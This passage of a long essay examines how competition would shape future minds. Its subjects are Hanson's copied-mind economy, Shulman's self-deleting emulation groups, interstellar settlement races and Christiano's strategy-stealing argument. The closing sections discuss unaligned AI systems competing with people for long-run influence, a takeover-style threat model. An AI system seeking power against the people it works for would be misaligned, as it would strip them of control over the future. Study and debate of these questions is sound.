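Copying continues until only the minds with the highest *q* × *h* break even. Hanson guesses that ems might work twelve hours per subjective day (a day as they experience it). If no mind could work more than twelve hours in twenty-four, the wage would settle at $2 per hour of work. A mind that worked a fifth less than the others would lose 20 cents for each hour it ran.

Leisure survives if it raises productivity enough to make up for the lost working time. A mind that takes a fifth of the working day off produces as much as one that doesn't if its remaining hours are 25% more productive, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Hanson counts leisure among the things a lineage can invest in, along with new skills and new copies, and expects selection to remove only the "frills" that don't contribute proportionally to long-run productivity. Bostrom left open whether music and friendship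 would count as frills.

Ems also have a cheaper way to stay fresh than resting. A newly woken em can make a copy to do one task and end the copy when the task is finished. Hanson calls these copies spurs and reckons that they cut costs by a factor of two or three. The arithmetic supports a factor of two, since a spur works every hour it runs and an ordinary em works one hour in two. He expects spurs to do most of the work and to make up most of the ems running at any moment. On his account, an em sees ending a spur as a question of whether it wants to remember the spur's work, not as a death. In 1994 he compared the loss to being too drunk to remember a party.

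### Whom lenders would copy

Lenders want their money back, so they look for capable people who learn quickly and value life even when it is hard. Hanson expects investors to seek out such people deliberately, which would change the population's values much faster than biological evolution could. Copying also fixes the weakest step in the general argument from selection, because a copy starts out agreeing with its original about everything, while children disagree with their parents.

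By 2016 Hanson estimated that most ems would be copies of about a thousand people, or one in eight million of those alive today. The copies of one person form a clan, known by a single name such as "John". He expects ems to match Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state in ability and drive. He also expects them to be conscientious, agreeable, calm, religious, married and fond of early mornings, and to love their jobs. A working em would have a subjective age of at least 50 most of the time.

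Some of what people value now remains common in this world. Ems have marriages, close colleagues, and beautiful virtual surroundings. Parenthood is rare, because a new adult copy arrives already trained and a child is almost never worth the expense. In 1994 Hanson named the wish for children as perhaps the hardest human value for selection to change. He did not expect a craze for copying to replace it. Ems who made copies just because they liked having many would multiply for a while, but they would invest badly and end up with a smaller share of both wealth and population.

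Caplan thinks lenders would be pickier still and choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve their employers without complaint. If he is right, much of the detail in the book is wrong, because Hanson often reasons that ems will do whatever ordinary people do in a similar situation. The objection is strong for routine work but weaker for jobs that involve judgment, bargaining or running a team, where a person who never objects may not be the best choice. Neither Caplan nor Hanson has evidence on how much of an em economy would consist of each kind of job.

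### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Some workers could be more extreme than spurs. Shulman argues that selection would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Much of their advantage would come from being able to delete members without anyone objecting.

Such a group could save a mind at its moment of peak alertness, run a copy for a short task, delete it, and start the next task with a fresh copy. Shulman thinks this alone might multiply output severalfold. The group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could try the software equivalents of drugs and brain surgery, most of which would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. It could also test one saved mind exhaustively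 for loyalty and delete each copy before experience changed its values. Members would then trust one another without contracts, and the group, unlike ordinary competitors, could limit its own numbers to keep its wages up.

In a market where everyone just breaks even, a small advantage is enough to make competitors lose money. Suppose each mind costs $1 an hour to run, and a superorganism gets 10% more output from each hour. It can break even when the wage for an ordinary hour's output is 91 cents. If it expands until the wage falls that far, every mind without the advantage loses 9 cents an hour.

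Shulman gives two reasons why an emulation might accept deletion. The first is the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not being the very same person. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. As Shulman acknowledges, this is limited support, because the duplicate in the survey carries on from the person, whereas a deleted emulation leaves behind only other copies of the same original. The second reason is that an emulation who cares only about her future copies would still have reason to train them to care about one another, because each would then look after the rest. Selection could start from only a few such people.

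One government could ban the practice, but if superorganisms let an economy double every few weeks, a country that allowed them would soon be far richer and stronger. That country might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism would see the deaths as no different from its routine deletions and would rebuild its numbers on captured hardware.

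The same loyalty could also end the competition. Copies of one tested mind could staff a police force that never drifted from its instructions, and rival superorganisms could monitor a treaty with joint teams that included copies from both. Shulman therefore thinks emulations make a singleton easier to create, which could lead to either a liberal constitution that nobody can overthrow or a permanent tyranny. He would prefer people to shape the outcome early by carefully choosing and testing the first emulations.

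### Owners and owned

Ordinary humans lose their jobs in this economy but may become very rich. If an investment kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson describes humans living far from the em cities, comfortably retired on their investments. He calls them marginalised, as foragers are today. Caplan objects that nobody would call foragers marginal if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. He says that, in plain English, Hanson predicts biological humans will have a great life.

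Caplan also doesn't believe in the rapid growth that the great life depends on. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, and would be amazed if an em economy even doubled today's growth rate. If assets grew at 6% a year, the $1,000 would become $1,060 in a year. The wage could fall just as low in this slower economy, as long as copies were cheap to make, so a person with small savings and no job would be in trouble.

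People who own nothing would be in trouble however fast the economy grew. In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify in advance, even by selling a share of their future wages while those were still worth something. If too few people did so and voters demanded help, he wanted governments to tax emulations and compensate the losers instead of banning copies. He conceded in a footnote that, measured per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

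Another danger is that ems simply take what humans own. Hanson compares this to short people plotting to kill tall people. The plotters would have reason to hold back, since they could be the next victims and some of their best friends are tall. He adds that violence is more common between groups that live apart and have different cultures, so he recommends integrating ems into society. His 2016 scenario seems to go against this advice, since its humans live far from the ems and think a thousand times more slowly.

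Caplan calculates that if each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the risk would be about 40% per human year. This assumes about a hundred generations per human year, so if ems run at a thousand times human speed, each generation lasts ten of their years. With 25-year generations, the risk is about 18%. The 0.5% is a guess, and Caplan doesn't expect the disaster, because he thinks selection for docility would make ems harmless. But the calculation shows why a legal order that has lasted for centuries might not reassure humans, since ems would live through centuries every few months.

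Property law could also make ems themselves property. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't motivate them with pain, and Hanson replies that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use it, which suggests it doesn't work well. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully. Hanson also argues that when wages barely cover the cost of running a mind, there is little profit in owning one. This removes much of the incentive to enslave ems, but not the incentive to hurt them if pain raises output.

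The dispute matters less if the law counts ems as persons, because a permissive framework already forbids torturing persons, but it would protect someone who tortured ems that were legally property. Extending the ordinary ban on force to ems would fully qualify as a ground rule, since it would not prescribe how anyone should live.

It would leave the wage at $1, however. Hanson thinks strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the fall in wages but would need strong surveillance. A milder rule would require anyone who makes a copy to give it enough capital to live on without working. This is also a ground rule, like a parent's duty to support a child. It would make copies more expensive, so lenders would move to countries without the rule.

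### Hanson's own verdict

Hanson regards present-day prosperity as an exception. In his 2009 essay "This is the Dream Time", which he quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Dreamtime Drift*, he argued that people in rich countries can live long and happily while acting on crazy beliefs, because wealth protects them from their mistakes. Our distant ancestors lived close to subsistence and had habits that suited their surroundings, and he expects our distant descendants to live this way too. Growth has to stop eventually. The industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years, and a million years at that rate would multiply its size by a number with about 20,000 digits. Unless some authority controls reproduction everywhere, population then catches up with wealth. Ems would make this happen much sooner, perhaps within a century or so, because their numbers can grow as fast as factories can build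 hardware for them.

In the book's opening chapters he writes that adaptive behaviour may hurt life overall, so he doesn't claim that whatever wins is good. But he rejects the idea that poverty makes a life worthless. Most animals and most humans who ever lived had near-subsistence incomes, about a billion people still do, and ems would at least be free of hunger, illness and grime. On the blog Overcoming Bias, he says that competition shaped the lives of all creatures with brains over half a billion years, and that those lives seem, on average, to have been worth living.

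Hanson was replying there to the writer Scott Alexander, who fears that competition will eventually force people's descendants to give up everything they value just to exist, and who hopes that a friendly superintelligent AI will prevent this. Hanson imagines descendants who communicate by text, lose interest in sound, and leave music to a minority while enjoying other arts. He doesn't find that terrible, and he wouldn't risk everything on a single all-powerful AI to avoid it. He expects descendants eventually to value reproduction directly and in the abstract, after which their values would no longer need to change.

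The example is easy because another art replaces music. Alexander fears a future in which nothing replaces it, and the fact that past lives had some room for play can't rule that out. Hanson's best reply is that an AI ruler might also destroy everything of value, so the fear doesn't favour either course.

Hanson has since become less relaxed. Fifteen years after the 2009 essay, he wrote that he hadn't reflected enough on how hard and painful a return to strong selection might be. In *Robin Hanson*, an episode of an interview series about what should follow humanity, Faggella summarises Hanson's more recent warning that the present world order is likely to collapse and that a more adaptive one will replace it.

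### Facts and values in the dispute

Some critics think the em economy would be a moral disaster even if everything went as Hanson describes. Hanson tries to reassure readers by pointing out that subsistence wages are historically normal. Caplan asks whether a middle-class American parent would feel better on hearing that her child faces the fate of almost every animal that ever lived. The comparison works against Hanson because the parent is thinking of what her child will lose. An em with no memory of a richer childhood may not feel any loss, but many ems would have such memories because their originals grew up as ordinary humans.

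It isn't even clear that ems are poor. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), another review, suggests that they could just as well be called rich people with high living expenses, and doubts that any objective unit of value would settle the matter. Whether ems have less leisure than humans is similarly unclear, because leisure can shrink as a share of life while its total amount grows. Suppose there are ten billion ems, one in ten is not a spur, and each of those has three hours of leisure per subjective day. At a thousand times human speed, they would enjoy about 3 trillion hours of leisure per calendar day, 75 times the 40 billion enjoyed by eight billion humans with five hours each. Leisure would still take up a much smaller share of life, and the spurs, who are most of the population, would have none.

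Hanson also says that most ems think it is good to be an em. But lenders would have picked them for that attitude, so a survey of ems would confirm that the selection had worked without necessarily showing that their lives were going well. If a good life is one that a person enjoys and endorses, the ems' reports are evidence that they live well, however they came to feel that way. If it also requires the freedom to be idle or to raise a child, a contented workaholic may be missing something without knowing it. More information about ems would not settle which view is right.

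What copied minds would feel is partly a factual question. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, raises the question of whether happiness helps a mind to work harder. If it does, competition would preserve it. If fear works better, the future Hanson describes would be much worse by his own standards. Hanson mostly leaves aside the harder question of whether copied minds would have feelings at all.

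Caplan and Hanson disagree most deeply about who counts. Caplan thinks of a person's descendants as biological humans and complains that the book says almost nothing about them, while Hanson counts the ems as descendants. In a comment on Econlib (2016), Hanson says that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think that moral value belongs to creatures containing many oxygen atoms. That is a caricature, since one can doubt that software has feelings without caring about chemistry, and such doubts would justify more caution than Hanson shows. When Caplan accused him of indifference to human extinction, Hanson answered that he had estimated a fall in the future's total value from 5.0 to 4.9, a huge harm if the total is huge. Someone who thinks ems have no experiences would put the second number near zero.

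Other readers may grant that ems matter and still dislike exchanging one comfortable life for a thousand hard ones. Hanson defends the exchange by comparing an em who makes copies to a parent who gives up wealth and free time to have children. In the book's chapter *Choices*, he says that any verdict depends on the criteria. He cites a study in which people judged possible societies in 2050 mainly by how warm, honest and caring their members would be, and gave little weight to pleasure, wealth or freedom. Hanson's ems, chosen for being agreeable and trustworthy, might do well by that standard. He isn't impressed by it, however, and suspects that people judge the far future this way to look moral to one another.

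## A race to settle space

A strong enough government could stop emulations from copying themselves and so keep their wages up. But perhaps no government could restrain settlers spreading between the stars, because its messages and police cannot travel faster than light and the settlers may be moving nearly that fast. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) works out how free competition would shape such settlers. Hanson wanted to explain why we see no alien civilisations, although the universe is old enough for them to have spread widely. Astronomers had mostly answered this by guessing what advanced beings would want. Hanson thought economics could do better, because a long enough competition would determine what the settlers want.

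### How the wave moves

The settlers travel as "seeds", packages of machinery and information that can turn the raw material around a star into a working economy. Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter about life a million years from now, puts their size anywhere between a grain of pollen and a battleship. Each generation goes through the same cycle:

1. A seed lands at an unoccupied star and builds mines, factories and power plants.
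2. The colony grows, and commands more resources the longer it stays.
3. It spends those resources on launching new seeds.
4. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy most of the seeds in flight.
5. The survivors land at other stars and start again.

An empty star goes to whoever reaches it first. An established colony is safe because invading it across interstellar space would take more resources than the star would provide. Theft is therefore rare even without police, and settlers compete only for what nobody owns yet.

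A colony chooses how long to grow, how many seeds to launch, how well to shield them, and how fast and how far to send them. Its descendants advance at

speed of advance = distance per generation ÷ time per generation

where the time includes both the growing and the flight. The settlers at the leading edge are those who make this ratio as large as possible while each colony still leaves, on average, at least one surviving successor. Without that condition, a colony could get ahead by launching one seed the day after it landed, but its line would soon die out.

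### Why slower settlers leave the edge

Suppose a colony starts with enough resources to launch one seed and doubles them every ten years. After 100 years it can launch 1,024 seeds. If one seed in 1,024 survives a flight of 10 light years, the colony leaves one successor. At a tenth of light speed, the flight takes another 100 years. Each generation therefore covers 10 light years in 200 years, so the colonies spread at 5% of the speed of light.

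If a better shield lets one seed in 512 survive, colonies that still wait 100 years leave two successors each, and their numbers grow. But a colony that launches after 90 years still leaves one successor, and its line advances at about 0.053c. Its descendants reach the fresh stars first, so the more numerous settlers who waited are no longer at the edge. Hanson concludes that a leading edge can be stable only when each colony there leaves one successor on average. If settlers could multiply and still keep up, some would launch earlier, leaving fewer successors but advancing faster.

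Another group grows just as fast but uses half of what it has built for something it values, such as raising children or writing music, and launches seeds with the other half. To launch 1,024 seeds it needs one more doubling, so it stays 110 years. Each generation takes 210 years, and the group advances at about 0.048c. After 10 million years the first group is 500,000 light years from home, and the second is about 24,000 light years behind it. The first group passed the stars that the second is now reaching about half a million years earlier.

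These settlers gave up half their wealth at every stop and lost only 5% of their speed, which seems like a good trade. In the earlier example of reinvestors and spenders, the spenders kept getting richer while their share fell. Here the two groups want the same empty stars, so each star one group settles is no longer available to the other.

The example needs a long race, though. In ten million years at 0.05c, the settlers would travel five times the width of the Milky Way. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) estimates that probes flying at 0.1c from near the centre could settle the whole galaxy in 500,000 years, if colonies take little time to send out new probes. At 0.05c it would take a million years, or 5,000 generations in the example, and the second group would then be about 2,400 light years behind.

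The race also makes Hanson's settlers infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave. Those at the edge never consume the returns, whereas Blume and Easley's patient trader ended up with nearly everything and could enjoy it. The settlers also invest heavily in shielding. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight, a shielded seed that suffers half the damage per light year survives one time in a million, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on it.

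### What has to be true

Hanson's 1998 paper and his later chapter rest on much the same assumptions:

- Nothing travels faster than light, and no aliens stand in the way.
- Technology has stopped improving, and everybody has about the same technology.
- Useful resources sit in small oases, such as stars, with almost nothing between them. Each oasis holds only a limited amount that a colony can use quickly.
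- Settlers gain little by developing neighbouring stars together.
- No seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light years in one flight. Losses rise with distance, so the fastest way to go far is to stop often.
- Invading a developed star doesn't pay.
- The settlers have varied values, and each colony passes its values on to the next with little change over many generations.
- No central authority coordinates them, and nobody can enforce a claim to a star before landing there.

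Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that this scenario will fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants. Those minimums imply an expected share of at least 0.25%, and his actual estimate may be much higher. He offers the scenario mainly as a clear baseline for comparison with other futures, and says he is neither praising nor criticising it.

The assumption about neighbouring stars matters more than it seems to. Hanson notes that on Earth, people far behind a frontier have often competed well with the people on it, because large settled economies are more productive. If a cluster of a thousand developed stars could build much better seeds than a lone colony, the settlers who stayed to build the cluster might overtake the pioneers.

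Others have denied that the settlers' values would vary. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons, so only the societies least likely to want an empire can settle much of the galaxy. This is also a selection argument, but with the opposite result, and Hanson quotes it as an example of the intuitive theorising he wants to replace. For the argument to work, self-destruction would have to eliminate almost every aggressive civilisation, and Sagan and Newman accepted that peaceful habits would have to extend to every individual. Settlers also don't need to be violent to join Hanson's race, because their seeds could take only empty stars. Self-destruction could therefore remove warlike societies and leave fast-growing ones untouched.

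### Life at the edge and behind it

Settlers at the edge would devote few resources to luxuries. Hanson compares their lives to those of wild animals and of the many humans who have lived at subsistence level, though he thinks they could still find value, nobility and happiness. He doesn't try to predict their music, languages or kinds of minds. The loss is therefore less certain than in Bostrom's first scenario, where nobody conscious remains. Settlers might still sing on a century-long flight, for example, if it added no weight and took no time from work.

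Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the edge, so what happens there matters more. Hanson at first expected it to be nearly deserted. He thought settlers who fell behind would keep their ancestors' ambitions and hurry after the wave, leaving any resource that was too slow to use. He compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. On this account, a wave of aliens could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago. One survey of 230 nearby stars like the sun found that matter around each star intercepts less than 1% of its light, which would make sense if collecting the rest took too long to be worthwhile.

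By 2008 Hanson thought more life could remain behind the frontier. A colony can leave a few members behind when it launches its seeds, and the disadvantage is so small that competition at the frontier would only weakly discourage it. If even a few colonies did this, the people left behind could fill the abandoned region with well-developed societies that latecomers could not drive out. Their values would depend on which of their ancestors had been inclined to stay, and could be almost anything, because the race would have done little to select for particular values.

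This weakens the case that the race destroys everything of value. Competition at the edge determines who passes through each region, but something close to chance determines who stays. Patient people might also follow in a slower wave and use what the fast one left unused. Hanson calls the neglect of such slower waves perhaps the most serious gap in his 1998 analysis. A wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is roughly 0.49.

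Cooperation might survive too. Hanson suggests that an intense race could favour "threads" of settlers who keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. They would gain an advantage by wasting fewer seeds, so cooperation, which people value, would help them win the race.

### Postponing the good things

In 2012 Carl Shulman asked how much speed settlers would lose by caring about something besides expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to spread at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since used the name "Locusts" in a wider argument about agents of this kind.

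Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as fast, because they could race first and enjoy themselves later. A self-replicating probe already has to carry a vast amount of data on engineering and navigation. An instruction to build happy societies once the race is over might add one part in a billion to that data. Since the data is only a small part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow the journey by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than the random variation from things like the spacing of stars.

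Shulman added that such a small handicap matters only if the race never ends. Over a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach, so the race stops after some billions of light years.

A little geometry shows how small the handicap has to be. Suppose two groups start at the same time, *d* light years apart, and the slower one moves at a fraction *k* of the faster one's speed. If both can fly straight to any star, the stars that the slower group reaches first fill a ball of radius

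*d* × *k* ÷ (1 − *k*²)

In the earlier example, *k* is 20/21. If the groups start 10 light years apart, the settlers who paused to make music get a ball about 100 light years in radius, and the others get everything else. With Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion, the radius is 5 trillion light years, hundreds of times farther than anyone could ever reach, so the two groups split what they can reach almost evenly. With a handicap of one part in a billion, the slower group would get about 3% of the reachable universe. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on his estimate being right to within a factor of a few hundred. The slower group would do better if rivals had to land on the way, because its colonies would then block their path.

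Hanson accepted the logic in a comment on Shulman's post, but said the strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control, because its followers have to compete as aggressively as everyone else until they have fallen too far behind to matter, and only then turn to other things. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. He expected mutations to be far rarer in probes than in living things, because computers can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors.

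Even rare mutations might be enough, because the probes would make so many copies. *SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of research on extraterrestrial intelligence, reports an argument that one highly successful mutant among self-replicating probes would replace the earlier types and keep multiplying. But by Shulman's figures, a mutant that only lost the instruction to build happy societies would be a trillionth faster, so it could hardly replace the others. A mutation that both changed a probe's goals and made it much faster would be more dangerous.

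Shulman's reply addresses who ends up with the stars more than how much of them is left, because the Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed as readily as the Locusts while the race was close. He expected them to burn less as the reachable universe filled up, since they would have no reason to burn the last stars they settled.

### Fewer stops

Hanson's settlers change because each short hop is another round of selection. Sandberg (2018) objects in *Space races* that settlers might not need short hops. Armstrong and Sandberg had argued in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation that already spans the stars could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe relatively easily. In their plan, a small fraction of one solar system's resources is enough to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe then copies itself, and the copies spread to every star in that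 galaxy.

This plan involves about two generations, compared with 50,000 in the worked example's 10-million-year race. Small differences in what colonies value have almost no chance to compound in so few generations, so the values the founders put into the probes would probably still be there when the probes landed.

But the plan does not end the race. Sandberg considers two groups starting from the same place at the same time. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group wins everything, because it can send probes to the same destinations and use its extra resources to make them faster. Even a delay that is tiny compared with a 100,000-year flight can lose a group the star. With few generations, the founders' wealth and starting date decide the outcome, and their values matter mainly if those values slow their preparations.

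Even that disadvantage has limits, since waiting can be worthwhile. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. A group can also settle its neighbourhood first and use the resources there to power a faster long flight. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sets off at 0.83c for a star 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would take 361 years at 0.55c if it left at once, but by gathering resources nearby first it arrives after 214 years.

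The disagreement over the number of stops depends mainly on how far a seed can fly before something destroys it. Hanson assumes that nobody can rely on a single flight of a million light years. The Milky Way is only a tenth that wide, so this assumption alone would still allow a few long flights to settle the galaxy. He rules them out only by also assuming that seeds travel fastest overall when they stop often. Sandberg finds that the number of probes needed to get one through rises exponentially with distance and with the density of dangerous dust. Losses are modest below some distance and grow without limit beyond it. He could not say what that distance is without a detailed model of the probe and the space it crosses. He estimates that large objects are too rare to matter and that a shielded probe could probably survive fine dust at moderate speeds, which favours long flights but does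 not settle the question.

### What speed costs

If settlers had to burn most of what they found to stay ahead, the race would destroy most of the universe's resources no matter who won. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) calls energy the main obstacle to interstellar travel, and a substantial one even for an advanced civilisation, because the energy a probe needs rises steeply near the speed of light. The table shows this rise by giving a probe's energy of motion as a multiple of the energy its mass would release if converted completely.

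| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Energy of motion | Years to cross 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 200,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 125,000 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 101,000 |
| 0.999 | 21 | 100,100 |

Launching faster probes is worth the extra energy up to a point. According to the LessWrong page *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, a civilisation could reach 116 million galaxies at 50% of light speed, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. Going from 80% to 99% takes nine times the energy and lets the civilisation reach more than five times as many galaxies. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 3.5 times the energy, but a probe covers the same distance less than 1% sooner.

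A single probe would take little of an advanced civilisation's energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates the energy of a small probe travelling at a tenth of light speed (0.1c) at around 10¹⁵ joules. A civilisation with a power supply of 10¹⁶ watts, several hundred times what humanity uses today, would produce that in about a tenth of a second. At 0.99c the same probe would need roughly 1,200 times as much, or about two minutes' output. Stopping requires extra energy. Sandberg calculates that a probe that brakes with a perfect rocket must have a launch mass nearly four times its payload if it travels at 87% of light speed, and about twenty times at 99.5%.

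He also asks what a group gains by burning more of what it has. Suppose it makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Their speed is then

*v* = *c* × √(1 − *f*²)

If half the mass goes into fuel, the probes reach about 87% of light speed. With 90% they reach 99.5%, and with 99% they reach 99.995%. Going from 90% to 99% makes the probes half a per cent faster but leaves a tenth as many of them. Their speed is probably also limited by the thin gas between the stars, which hits a fast probe like a beam of radiation. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, although a long, thin probe could go faster.

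Once everyone travels near the speed limit, extra fuel helps little. Sandberg concludes that the fuel for the whole expansion would be very small compared with the resources it reaches. But he allows that settlers could use up any amount of resources if flights are so dangerous that they need enormous numbers of probes to get one through, or if rivals at the speed limit keep launching more probes to improve their odds.

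In a 2026 online discussion, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, the computer engineer Wei Dai cited Hanson's paper as a reason to doubt that settlers with good values can keep their share by copying their rivals, because the copying might use up what they are competing for. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a civilisation could probably send an enormous number of probes at close to top speed with a very small fraction of its resources, so using more resources wouldn't help. He added that he hadn't looked into it seriously and might be totally wrong.

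Dai first answered with a passage written by a language model, which said that a slight increase in speed near the speed of light takes exponentially more energy. This is an overstatement, since each extra nine, from 0.99c to 0.999c and so on, multiplies the energy by a little over three. Another participant objected that with enough nines the gain in speed stops mattering, and Dai conceded that the passage wasn't conclusive.

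He then argued that settlers could spend their resources on more ships if more speed was no use, and illustrated this with a simple game. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends some amount *c* of what it owns and wins a share of the new galaxy in proportion to its spending. Player A ends up with

(0.5 − *c*A) + *c*A ÷ (*c*A + *c*B)

When both players spend 0.25, neither can do better by spending a different amount. They split the new galaxy evenly and end up with 0.75 each. If both had spent only a token amount, they would have had almost 1 each, so the competition destroyed about a quarter of their total resources.

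The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If the players were competing for ten galaxies, each would spend everything it owned, and together they would use up one galaxy out of eleven, or about 9%. For a thousand galaxies, the loss would be about 0.1%. A single race for a very large prize therefore wastes only a small share of the total. The waste builds up if the winners have to spend what they won on each following race, so this dispute also depends on the number of stops.

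The loss also depends on how quickly a colony can turn a star into fuel. A colony that stays 100 years and uses all the light of a star like the sun takes about one fifty-millionth of the light the star has left to give. Dai suggested that settlers might be able to convert a star's mass directly into energy, for example with small black holes, in which case a colony might burn most of its star before moving on. Another participant, who had spent some time on the question, pointed out that Hanson never estimated what fraction of the total his settlers would lose, and that his papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. This participant used to think that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of the galaxy's resources and now puts the chance at about 30%. Without a good estimate of how fast anyone could use up a star, the evidence doesn't seem to support a firmer conclusion.

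### Rules made before departure

Sandberg doubts that settlement has to be wasteful, but he thinks that starting with bad rules, or none, could still lead to enormous waste, because settlers can't enforce agreements once they are far apart. He thinks most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the very distant future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

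According to Hanson, the opportunity would pass once enough settlers with different aims are moving away too fast for threats or rewards from the centre to reach them in time to change what they do. While the economy near Earth is growing and innovating quickly, later and better-equipped ships can catch anyone who leaves without permission, but this advantage shrinks as growth slows.

Hanson describes the extreme alternative as a stable central government that keeps every settler close to one standard personality for a million years. If that personality preferred slow settlement, settlement would be slow. This outcome would be designed, since the government would decide what everyone wants. Shulman's Eudaimonians need only a way to make their own probes keep their instructions, and they don't have to control what anyone else launches.

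A rule could limit how much of any star a colony may burn as fuel, much as a fishing quota limits the catch but not what people do with the fish. The settlers would have to build the limit into every seed before launch, and inspectors would have to check the seeds while they were still within reach. Assigning ownership of empty stars in advance would also remove the reason to race, if people who arrived centuries later respected the claims. Either rule would be easy to keep if Greenblatt and Sandberg are right about the physics, since nobody would gain much by breaking it. If Dai is right, a single group could gain a great deal by breaking it, and the people who made the rule would find out too late to respond.

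## Agents that value only growth

Shulman's Eudaimonians lose almost nothing in the race because they can do whatever the Locusts do and enjoy the results later. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applies a general form of this reasoning to people competing with AI systems that don't share their aims. He assumes that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that wins them about as much influence. This influence must be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to use it for.

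The name "strategy stealing" comes from a proof about games. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a method that always won. The first player could then make any opening move, pretend to be going second, and use the same method. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such method exists. The proof works only because an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. Similarly, copying a rival in the real world is useful only if doing so doesn't ruin what the copier cares about.

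### Why good values might keep up

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI systems control 1%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group can do as well as the AI systems, then by symmetry each ends up with 1% of the influence over the future, and people together end up with 99%. Christiano takes this argument from another researcher, Jessica Taylor, and it depends on the strategy-stealing assumption.

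If the assumption is true, an agent's values don't affect how fast it gains power. Step 3 in the general argument for selection, that some traits make an agent grow faster, would then be false of values. People could therefore keep their love of music through any amount of competition.

Christiano lists ways the assumption could fail. AI may be so hard to align that people have no trustworthy system of their own to do the copying. People may have to make their systems slower or more cautious to keep them safe. They may quarrel where a single AI system would follow one plan. They may also care less about the distant future than the AI does, and so invest less in it.

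He expects this last difference to give the AI only a one-time advantage. If people spend nine-tenths of their 99 units on themselves and invest the remaining 9.9 for the long run, while the AI invests its whole unit, people hold 91% of what is invested. Their share stays at 91% if both sides then grow equally fast. The spenders in the earlier example did much worse because they gave up part of their growth every year.

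In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of the universe's potential value, if on reflection they would wish they had cared more about the long run. He also doubted that people can copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI that defers to its user's wishes will carry out the user's mistakes, and a rival without such a user won't make them. Dai therefore thought nobody had justified treating successful copying as the default.

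Christiano answered that he was imagining a user who tells an AI something like "make me money and keep me in control of it" and leaves the choice of business to the AI, rather than one who orders it to found a car company. Dai pointed out that Christiano had elsewhere described AI systems doing much narrower tasks, such as arranging an appointment, and suspected him of using the narrow version to argue for safety and the broad one to argue for competitiveness. Christiano replied that the narrow methods are used in one step of training. The finished system would learn from an even more capable one, whose judgments about which resources are worth having would reflect everything a rival knows. Whether people can copy a clever rival then depends on whether this training works, an engineering problem that would be the same whatever people valued.

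### Labour, values and the things valued

Carlsmith discussed the assumption in a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?". He starts from the suspicion that competition rewards power, that power and goodness differ, and that an agent therefore improves its chances whenever it sacrifices some goodness for power. He thinks this suspicion mixes up several problems, some much easier than others.

He distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Most workers today work partly for their own good, so the three usually go together, but they don't have to. For example, an AI system could earn money and fight wars on behalf of people who do neither.

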